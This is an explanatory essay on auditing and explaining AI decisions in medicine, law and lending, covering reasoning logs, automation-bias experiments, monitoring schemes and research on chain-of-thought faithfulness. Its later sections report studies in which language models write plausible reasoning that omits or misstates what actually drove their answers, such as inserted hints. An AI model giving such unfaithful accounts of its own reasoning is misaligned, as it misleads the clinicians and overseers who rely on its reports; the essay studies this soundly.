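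Alu and Oluwadare have not built the system, and the sepsis case is imaginary. They acknowledge that retrieval systems can attach the wrong citation to a claim, and their critic could make the same mistake. The "inference chain" also combines two kinds of evidence. Software can log the retrieved sentences, but any intermediate reasoning in that field would be text written by the model. An auditor who replayed the entry would see which sentences the model received, but would have to rely on the model's own account of how it combined them. The listed fields also omit the model's version and the doctor's response. Alu and Oluwadare plan to begin testing by running the system with and without its checks and measuring how often the citations support the claims.

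### How experts judged DeepRare

A more developed example is DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. A language model coordinates more than 40 specialised tools, which search medical literature and past cases, standardise descriptions of symptoms and analyse genetic data. The model proposes diagnoses, then searches for evidence for and against them. If it rejects them all, it gathers more evidence. The doctor receives a ranked list of diseases, each with a chain of reasoning that links to its sources.

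Given only the patient's symptoms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases on average across the test datasets. The next best system, a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 33%. Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five experienced physicians on 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of them, and the physicians in 54.6%. The physicians could use search engines but not AI, and worked from the same standardised list of symptoms as DeepRare, without seeing the patients.

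Ten specialists in rare diseases then reviewed the reasoning for 180 cases. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, an article on Lifespan.io, they judged whether each cited reference was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues report 95.4% agreement and conclude that the intermediate steps are medically valid and traceable, which is a broader claim than the one the specialists assessed. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the figure as a mean score for reference accuracy, with three specialists rating each case.

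The score therefore shows that DeepRare cited sound and relevant sources, a real achievement for a language model, but not that the specialists accepted 95.4% of the diagnoses or that the sources determined the ranking. DeepRare can cite a reliable article about a disease while wrongly diagnosing a patient with it, and its first choice was wrong in over 40% of cases in the main tests. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* evaluates its own system differently, by whether evidence can be traced for each of the patient's features when doctors are deciding between two particular diseases. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomes DeepRare's evidence-linked approach but notes that its clinical impact remains unproven.

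### The record for the referral letter

The hospital could add a search tool for the guideline to the design suggested earlier, in which a language model extracts the facts and ordinary code applies the criteria. The record for the hoarse patient might look like this (all entries are invented):

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Referral model 4.2, with its settings | Software log |
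| Prompt | Instructions, version 12, and the whole letter, including the heading "Routine referral" | Software log |
| Passage retrieved | Guideline, third edition, section 2: urgent appointment if over 45, hoarse for more than three weeks and no other explanation | Search tool |
| Findings extracted | Age 58; hoarse for five weeks; other explanation: yes, "she had a cold at the start" | Language model |
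| Guideline rule applied | 58 > 45: true. 5 > 3: true. No other explanation: false | Code |
| Output | Routine | Code |
| Reviewer's action | Nurse changed the mark to urgent at 10:42 because the cold had cleared up within a week | Nurse |

The nurse can find the mistake in seconds. The system used the right guideline and compared the numbers correctly, so the mistake must be in the findings, and the quoted sentence about the cold shows her where to look in the letter. If she had confirmed the mark instead, the record would show that too, and the hospital could investigate whether staff were approving marks without checking them.

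An auditor can use the last column to judge how far to trust each entry. The software log, the search result and the comparisons are constructive. The extracted findings are the model's claims about the letter, but the quotations make them easy to check. The record cannot show whether the heading led the model to treat the cold as an explanation.

To find out, the hospital would have to run the letter through the same model again without its heading. A hospital that rents a model usually cannot keep a copy. If the vendor replaced the model and the patient complained a year later, a new run would show only how the new model treats her letter. The stored record would be the only evidence of what the old system did. Nobody could repeat the extraction, though anyone could still repeat the comparison of five weeks with three, because that step is ordinary code.

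The hospital should therefore test the effect of headings on a sample of letters while it still has access to the model, and keep the results with the version number. Guidelines also change, so Alu and Oluwadare would log every update to their library so that an auditor could see what it contained on the day of a decision. A 2026 medical review, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, similarly recommends that the outputs of such systems be version-controlled, traceable to their sources and open to review by clinicians.

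### What a complete log can miss

A log records only the steps that the system took, and in many designs a language model chooses those steps. If DeepRare's model never searched for the patient's actual disease, every recorded step could be accurate and well sourced, and the diagnosis could still be wrong. Fixed plans reduce this danger by requiring certain steps, but a fixed plan for thousands of rare diseases would be much harder to write than one for three criteria.

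The log also doesn't show how much weight the model gives each result. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) explains how this weighting can go wrong in legal research. A system may retrieve a special rule that applies to the case, but the model may follow the general rule instead because its training data included far more text about it. The log would show that the system retrieved the special rule, so a lawyer could easily assume that the model had used it.

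Magesh and colleagues tested vendors' claims that retrieval makes legal answers reliable. They put more than 200 questions to three commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported a claim. Retrieval helped but did not come close to eliminating hallucinations. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to their legal databases, did so 43% of the time, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on the legal website LLRX.

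Two of the errors show why a citation needs more than one check. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool attributed a statement to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, which a simple lookup would catch. LexisNexis's tool relied on a standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lookup would find that case, so catching the mistake would require checking whether it was still good law.

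LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to have tested older versions, so these rates may not describe the products lawyers use now. Newer models may misattribute less often, but a record of retrieved documents will still not show that a document supports the claim beside it. In the referral record, for instance, the quotation about the cold is accurate but does not support the finding.

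### Reasons written after the decision

Some systems produce reasons that played no part in the decision. *SHIELD* (Alili, McKane and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cancer patients whose disease may have spread to their bones. A classifier reads a radiology report and assigns it to one of three categories: no referral to a bone cancer specialist, referral, or high-risk referral because of a possible fracture. A second model, Llama 3.1, then writes the explanation from the report and the category.

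The second model must justify whatever decision the classifier made. If the classifier chose "no referral", the prompt requests findings that "would support NOT referring this patient". The second model cannot see the classifier's computation and is not asked whether it agrees. In a test on 84 reports, the classifier correctly identified all 37 patients who needed no referral, but it labelled 5 of the 18 high-risk reports as ordinary referrals. For those five, the prompt would request reasons to refer the patient to a specialist, and a fluent, accurate answer could make it harder to notice that the case was urgent.

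Alili and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the explanations matched the way clinicians reason, not to explain the classifier's internal mechanics. Yet they also present the explanations as a way for clinicians to understand why the system prioritised a case, which the explanations cannot reliably show.

The evaluation compared 74 terms from an orthopaedic specialist with the 199 terms in the explanations, and 13 terms appeared in both. Another language model then rated how similar the remaining terms were in meaning. For example, it scored "femoral head" and "femur" at 0.944 out of 1. The results suggest that the explanations use suitable medical language, but they don't establish whether the classifier relied on any of the findings the explanations mention.

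If the hospital added such a model to its referral system, the model could easily give the same misleading reason about the cold. A log of the steps would at least show that the system chose the mark before requesting any reasons, so a reviewer would know not to treat the reasons as the basis for the decision.

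## The case for testing results instead of asking for reasons

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Some philosophers and medical researchers would judge AI systems the same way, by their results rather than their reasons. They make a strong case that no explanation can replace a test. They also claim that seeing a system's reasons does little to help reviewers catch errors. Older studies support this claim, but recent experiments with language models give mixed results. Testing also has a limit: a patient or a rejected borrower cannot learn from a test result why the system decided as it did in their case.

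### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors used aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They have also trusted convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it. They developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

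Supporters of testing conclude that a good explanation is weak evidence that a treatment or a machine works. They add that doctors' judgements are often opaque too. A specialist who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly how, and may later give reasons that had little to do with the decision. A hospital can at least run an AI system on thousands of cases and count its mistakes. If it chooses a readable system over a more accurate opaque one, more patients will go undiagnosed or have needless tests. When a readable system is worth those extra errors is a separate question.

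In a well-known case, a neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could read and change. Supporters of testing reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for an untested decision, such as who could safely go home. But a trial of that decision might harm patients before it exposed the problem, whereas a doctor who can read the weight for asthma may notice it beforehand.

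Supporters also argue that explanations of single decisions can reassure people without informing them. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say that after-the-fact rationales give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand a black box. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that researchers who studied heatmaps for medical images found them not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations but wants developers to build readable models instead. The alternative, which Grote calls reliabilism in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is to trust a system because it has proved reliable.

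### What a hospital would have to show

Supporters would replace the demand for reasons with prospective trials, results for each group of patients, monitoring after deployment and the authority to withdraw the system.

A prospective trial follows new patients and compares the system with current practice on an outcome that matters to them. For the referral system, the hospital could randomly assign each letter to a nurse working with the system or to a nurse working alone, and count the cancers found late in each group. Comparing the system's marks with old ones would be quicker, but it would give the system a good score for copying staff who had followed the heading. After the trial, the hospital would use the system only for the kind of letter it had tested, so a good result on hoarseness would not justify using it for letters about breast lumps. Regulators similarly approve a drug for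 particular conditions.

An average can hide a group for whom the system works badly, and measuring accuracy in a small group takes a large trial. Suppose a trial covers 10,000 letters, 300 of them about patients who have cancer, and the system marks 270 of those 300 urgent (these numbers are invented). It has caught 90% of the cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. If 30 of the 300 patients speak little English and the system catches 27 of them, the rate is again 90%, but the interval is about 73% to 98%. The hospital could not rule out that the system misses a quarter of the cancers in that group.

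The hospital could also detect the misleading heading by comparing results by subgroup, without any explanation from the system. It would probably find more missed cancers among letters headed "Routine referral" than among the rest, but someone would have to think of making that comparison.

Finally, someone needs the authority to switch the system off immediately, and the nurses need enough practice to sort letters without it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose similar safeguards for banks.

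### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Even a well-tested system is sometimes wrong, so a hospital would still want explanations if they reliably helped reviewers catch its mistakes. Much of the evidence that they don't comes from research on automation bias (over-reliance on automated advice), which also concerns the FDA.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

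To test whether explanations could limit such damage, Jabbour and colleagues surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states in 2022 and early 2023, according to The Hospitalist. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed the patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half the participants saw explanations with the AI's predictions. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4% with a standard model and explanations but fell by 11.3% with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

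Those explanations were visual, so the result may not apply to written reasoning. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour still called for better tools to show clinicians why a model makes specific decisions.

### Experiments with visible reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and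 colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Spitzer and colleagues' own figures give this conclusion limited support. Prompting GPT-4 to reason also changed its answers, raising its score from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They accepted more of the right ones, but mainly where the explanation contained errors, which is hard to reconcile with careful checking. The reasoning had no significant effect when the analysis included only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format. However, that comparison left out cases where AI support made a larger difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured showing the reasoning.

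*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study in which 125 people each judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not check the answers themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, but acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that reasoning increased acceptance regardless of correctness.

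Palod and colleagues also tested explanations that another model wrote afterwards. A one-sided defence of the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0%, while arguments both for and against it lowered acceptance to 46.9%. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Researchers have studied lawyers and loan officers much less than doctors. The closest evidence for legal work is an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) that used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw its written explanation. The rates in the paper imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so people with explanations outperformed it, while people who saw only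 its answers would have done better to copy them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, but a loan application or a referral letter may not.

The table compares people who saw only the AI's answer with people who also saw its reasoning. The ranges for Spitzer and colleagues depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted or not corrected, answer only | Wrong answers accepted or not corrected, with reasoning |
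|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | 81–90% | 91–94% | 25–31% | 30% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60% | 75% | 54% | 54% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 62.5% | 89% | 72.5% | 52.5% |

Reasoning helped people accept right answers in all three experiments, but only the LSAT participants corrected more of the wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. For a hospital, this favours showing the nurse the sentence that supports each finding over giving her a longer argument.

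Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. Hospitals therefore need to test the reviewer and the system together.

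*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of such systems use written cases or structured tasks. Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial of a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is reassuring, but the notes might not reveal subtler influence, and the comparison does not show what visible reasoning contributes.

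### Trust without accuracy

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues found the one-sided defence helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation, although it led them to accept wrong answers most often. They found the full reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they became suspicious and judged 66.7% of answers correctly, partly because most of those answers were wrong.

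*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that participants trusted the model mainly when they agreed with its verdict, even if its reasoning was flawed. Those who trusted it more also detected fewer errors. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, possibly because people are used to filling in unstated premises in everyday arguments. The hospital's reviewer would have the same difficulty with a justification that mentions the cold but leaves out the heading.

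Seeing an AI's reasoning may also lead reviewers to neglect what they already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people first made their own decision and then saw an AI recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning. The reasoning increased their trust but led them to rely less on knowledge only they had. For example, a nurse might know that one practice's software prints "Routine referral" on every letter, but a fluent paragraph about the patient's cold could lead her to overlook this.

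Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But *AI Consilium* reports that Umerenkov and colleagues found model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

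### A minute for each letter

The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had no time limit. GPT-4's reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. A nurse reading 240 words a minute would need about 47 seconds to read the reasoning, which would leave 13 seconds of her minute for the letter. Current reasoning models can write far more for a difficult case, and 3,000 words would take her over 12 minutes.

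Long reasoning is also harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder. Summaries save time but may not solve this problem. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, among participants who thought they might solve a question given more time, those who saw a summary correctly judged only 51.8% of answers, a lower share than with any other kind of explanation. A short list of the guideline's criteria, each with a quotation from the letter, would suit the nurse better than long reasoning or a summary.

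### What tests leave out

No trial can cover everything that doctors might write to a system that accepts any text. If no errors of a certain kind occur in a trial of n letters, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a trial of 1,000 letters with no such errors, there could therefore still be about 150 in the next 50,000. This estimate assumes that future letters resemble the ones in the trial, but a letter might come from a new practice with different software or discuss two patients at once. A reviewer who can see the extracted facts may catch a fault that never occurred in the trial. Grote accordingly treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it prevents people from knowing whether a model will work elsewhere or from making good decisions with it.

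Populations change too. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes "silent failure", where a system seems to run normally while its clinical usefulness declines. It argues that incident reports detect gradual decline poorly because hospitals designed them for separate, recognisable events. In the referral system, a cancer that the hospital wrongly treats as routine may go undiscovered for months.

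Finally, a trial measures how a system performs across a group, but doesn't explain individual decisions. Even if a bank proves that its system is right about 95% of applicants, a refused customer can't tell whether she is among the other 5%, or which fact to dispute. A general accuracy figure would not have satisfied the Court of Justice in the case of the refused phone contract. However, explanations do not automatically serve the people affected either. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

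A counterfactual can partly reconcile the two views, because it gives the customer a reason by testing the system on her own case.

### Continuous assurance

Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, want hospitals to keep testing a system for as long as they use it, while also keeping its reasoning open to audit. They propose numerical alarms:

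| Measure | What it tracks | Proposed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Population Stability Index (PSI) | How far the mix of inputs has shifted | Above 0.1, investigate; above 0.2, retrain |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | How well the system ranks patients with a condition above those without it | A fall of more than 5% |
| Calibration slope | Whether predicted risks match observed outcomes | A deviation of more than 20% |
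| Brier score | The average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome | A rise of more than 15% |

The PSI divides the inputs into categories and adds up (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ), where eᵢ is the original share of inputs in category i and aᵢ is the current share. Suppose patients over 65 made up 30% of the hospital's letters during the trial and now make up 50%. The PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.5/0.3) + (−0.2) × ln(0.5/0.7), or about 0.17. The hospital should investigate, but the shift alone would not trigger retraining.

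An alarm triggers one of three alerts: yellow for investigation, orange for recalibration and red for a return to the previous version. People then assess the clinical impact and look for the cause. Al-Horani and Tadesse also recommend retraining every six to twelve months, with data from at least 5,000 patient encounters. They acknowledge that each institution must adjust the thresholds to its own patients and risk tolerance.

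Much of this scheme requires a model that outputs probabilities and that the hospital can retrain. The referral system outputs only "urgent" or "routine", so the hospital could not calculate a calibration slope or a meaningful Brier score from them. If the hospital rents the foundation model, it usually cannot retrain the model, and it can return to an earlier version only if the vendor still offers one.

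Another part of Al-Horani and Tadesse's proposal would suit the hospital better. They recommend tracking how often clinicians override the system, how long they take to respond, and whether their disagreements cluster. If nurses kept changing "routine" marks on letters from one practice, the hospital would have a reason to look at that practice's letters and might find the heading without having suspected it beforehand. But this depends on nurses noticing errors, and a low override rate could mean either that the system works well or that the nurses have stopped checking.

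### Explanation in proportion to risk

Yang, Liu and Liu propose stricter oversight the more independently a system acts and the more serious its clinical consequences are. They exclude simple administrative tools that could not plausibly affect care. A hospital could apply the same principle to explanations. It might require none for room bookings, but require a finding and a supporting quotation for each criterion when the referral system marks a letter routine. An "urgent" mark could need less explanation, because a specialist will soon see the patient. If the hospital removed the nurse's review, it would need stronger test results and closer monitoring, because nobody would catch an error before it took effect.

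The hospital can also test whether the explanations help. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. This avoids the problem in the radiology experiment, where the reasoning came with different diagnoses. The hospital could give all its nurses the same old letters and marks, including some known errors, but show the extracted facts to only half the nurses. It would then compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct marks it changed and how long it took. If the facts made no difference, the hospital could remove them from the nurses' screens but keep them on file for patients who want to challenge a decision.

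## Do written steps show what produced the answer?

Many researchers present a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used the technique and estimated that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in two high-stakes fields, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Barez and colleagues argue that such papers claim too much. Experiments largely support one part of this argument, that written steps can influence an answer and still omit something that decided it, and that a reader usually can't tell from the text.

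Part of their argument is that a transformer processes information in many places at once, whereas a text puts one step after another, so the text can follow only one of several routes to an answer. They cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model combined memorised patterns for numbers of roughly that size with a more exact calculation, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. This is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks.

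Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using chains of thought to communicate, but not treat them as sufficient for interpretability without further verification. They also recommend assessing faithfulness rigorously, with the decisions people will base on the text in mind, and developing causal tests, which change something and check whether the answer changes.

The standard behind these proposals is demanding. Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require sound reasoning, so under it a model that reasons badly and writes down that reasoning has given a faithful explanation.

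### Three kinds of causal test

Suppose the referral system writes that the patient is over 45, that she has been hoarse for more than three weeks, that a cold explains the hoarseness, and that her letter is therefore routine.

The simplest test is to change the steps. The hospital could change the third one to "the cold cleared up within a week and does not explain the hoarseness", return the edited text to the model and let it finish. If the mark becomes urgent, it depended on what that step said. The test cannot show why the model wrote the original step, which may have been because of the heading "Routine referral". An unchanged mark would be weaker evidence that the step didn't matter, because models often have several ways to reach the same answer and can use another when one is blocked. For example, a model may still answer that the square root of 144 is 12 after someone deletes the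 step "144 = 12 × 12". Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, which alone could make the model behave oddly.

Another approach is to train a second model, called a verifier, to distinguish chains that produced an answer from chains that did not. Developers pair the chain that a model wrote before answering with a plausible substitute, made by deleting or altering critical steps. If the verifier picks the original chain on new questions, it could screen thousands of letters, though its verdict on any one letter would be only a prediction. The training labels are also correct only if the original chains produced their answers, which is the point in dispute. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers perform poorly on unfamiliar reasoning.

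The most direct test changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute and pass on. Researchers look for activations linked to a written step, remove them or replace them with values from another run, and measure the effect on the answer. This can show that those activations influence the answer, but the written step may still misdescribe what they do, and the change may also disturb other parts of the computation. The test also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model rarely has.

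Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran such a test on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was looking for security flaws in code. They found a pattern of activations associated with the step in which the model identifies a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The difference suggests that the activations associated with the step affect the verdict, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

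### Answers inserted into the question

Much of the evidence on omissions comes from hint experiments, in which researchers insert something that shifts the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Richards and colleagues gave six small open models questions on school science, arithmetic and general facts. They asked each question with and without a hint, which was the correct answer presented as the user's guess. The hint raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points.

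For each model, the researchers then took 30 cases in which the guess had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The first author read all 180 explanations and checked whether each acknowledged the guess and, if not, whether its reasoning was valid.

For one model, DeepSeek-Qwen 7B, the paper reports that 90% of the explanations omitted the guess and that 55.6% of those were logically valid. This means that 27 of the 30 explanations omitted it and 15 of those 27 were valid. In half of the cases, therefore, a reader would have found a sound argument with no sign of the inserted answer. The same arithmetic gives these counts for all six models:

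| Model | Explanations that omitted the guess (of 30) | Of these, logically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 (100%) | 14 (46.7%) |
| OLMo 7B | 30 (100%) | 11 (36.7%) |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA 8B | 29 (96.7%) | 17 (58.6%) |
| Mistral 8B | 29 (96.7%) | 15 (51.7%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28 (93.3%) | 15 (53.6%) |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 27 (90.0%) | 15 (55.6%) |

Of the 173 explanations that omitted the guess, 87 were valid and so, unlike the invalid ones, gave a careful reader no reason for doubt.

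In the experiment, only one person labelled the explanations, the questions were fairly simple, and the models always received the same instructions. Richards and colleagues do not claim rates for particular models. They also make no claim about unaltered questions, because they know of no reliable way to measure how often explanations of those questions' answers hide something. Their conclusion that chains of thought are "structurally post-hoc" therefore goes further than their evidence.

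The guess may also have corrected some answers by helping the model reply in the right form. On the yes-or-no questions, every model scored below 44% without the guess, which is worse than chance, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been unusable replies.

### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Richards and colleagues did not test whether the valid steps had contributed to the answers. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this matters because hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain could accurately report part of what produced the answer without mentioning the hint. They claim only that omitting the hint does not prove a chain unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

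Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint, each pointing to an answer that was wrong or at least different from the model's first answer. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a set of black squares marking an option. Judged only by whether they mentioned the hint, at least 80% of the explanations from three small models were unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced those explanations with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had affected those answers.

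If the answer stays the same when its explanation is removed, the result is harder to interpret. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), this happens mostly when the model already has a strong belief about the question, and it is a poor indicator of unfaithfulness. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues also found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially. Replacing the explanation tests whether it influenced the answer, while a hint experiment tests whether the explanation disclosed one particular influence, so an explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

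To separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question. Suppose that n of them give the hinted answer and that c of those mention the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k explanations drawn from the n mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the researchers average the result over all questions. In an invented example where 20 responses follow the hint and 2 of them mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@8 is 65%.

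With the professor's opinion, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata or the squares, extra responses barely helped any of the three. A larger reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, improved with every kind of hint, and improved most with the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. In their abstract, they attribute this to tight limits on length, but they sampled more explanations and did not test longer ones. Their measure also rises if even a few explanations mention the hint, so it describes what a model can write in many attempts, whereas a patient or customer receives one explanation.

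They reply that random mentions would have produced similar growth for all three hints. But a hint that a model rarely mentions would also produce a nearly flat line. If the model mentioned it in one of every thousand explanations, faithful@16 would be under 2%. The language model that looked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine ones.

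Causal mediation analysis supports their case better. It divides a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. For the referral letter, the hospital would compare three combinations (the probabilities are invented):

| Letter | Chain of thought | Probability of "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the heading | Written without the heading | 10% |
| With the heading | Written without the heading | 30% |
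| Without the heading | Written with the heading | 70% |

Adding the heading to the letter but keeping the old text raises the probability by 20 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Leaving the heading out but using the text the model wrote with the heading present raises it by 60 points, which is the indirect effect. The heading would have worked mainly by leading the model to write that a cold explained the hoarseness, even if the text never mentioned the heading.

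With the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a measurable indirect effect for all three small models on every task, although the explanations did not mention the professor. This is good evidence that the text influenced the answer. It is weaker evidence that each step did, because a chain that states its conclusion early can pass that conclusion on to the answer even if the model did not use the steps before it.

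How much an omission matters depends on what someone needs the explanation for. A nurse can fix this one letter by correcting the sentence about the cold, without knowing about the heading. But the hospital needs to know about the heading because it will affect other letters. For a refused customer in Europe, an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor would probably fall short of the Court of Justice's standard, whether researchers call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

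### Contradictions without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for misleading explanations in answers to ordinary questions, with nothing inserted into the prompts. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no.

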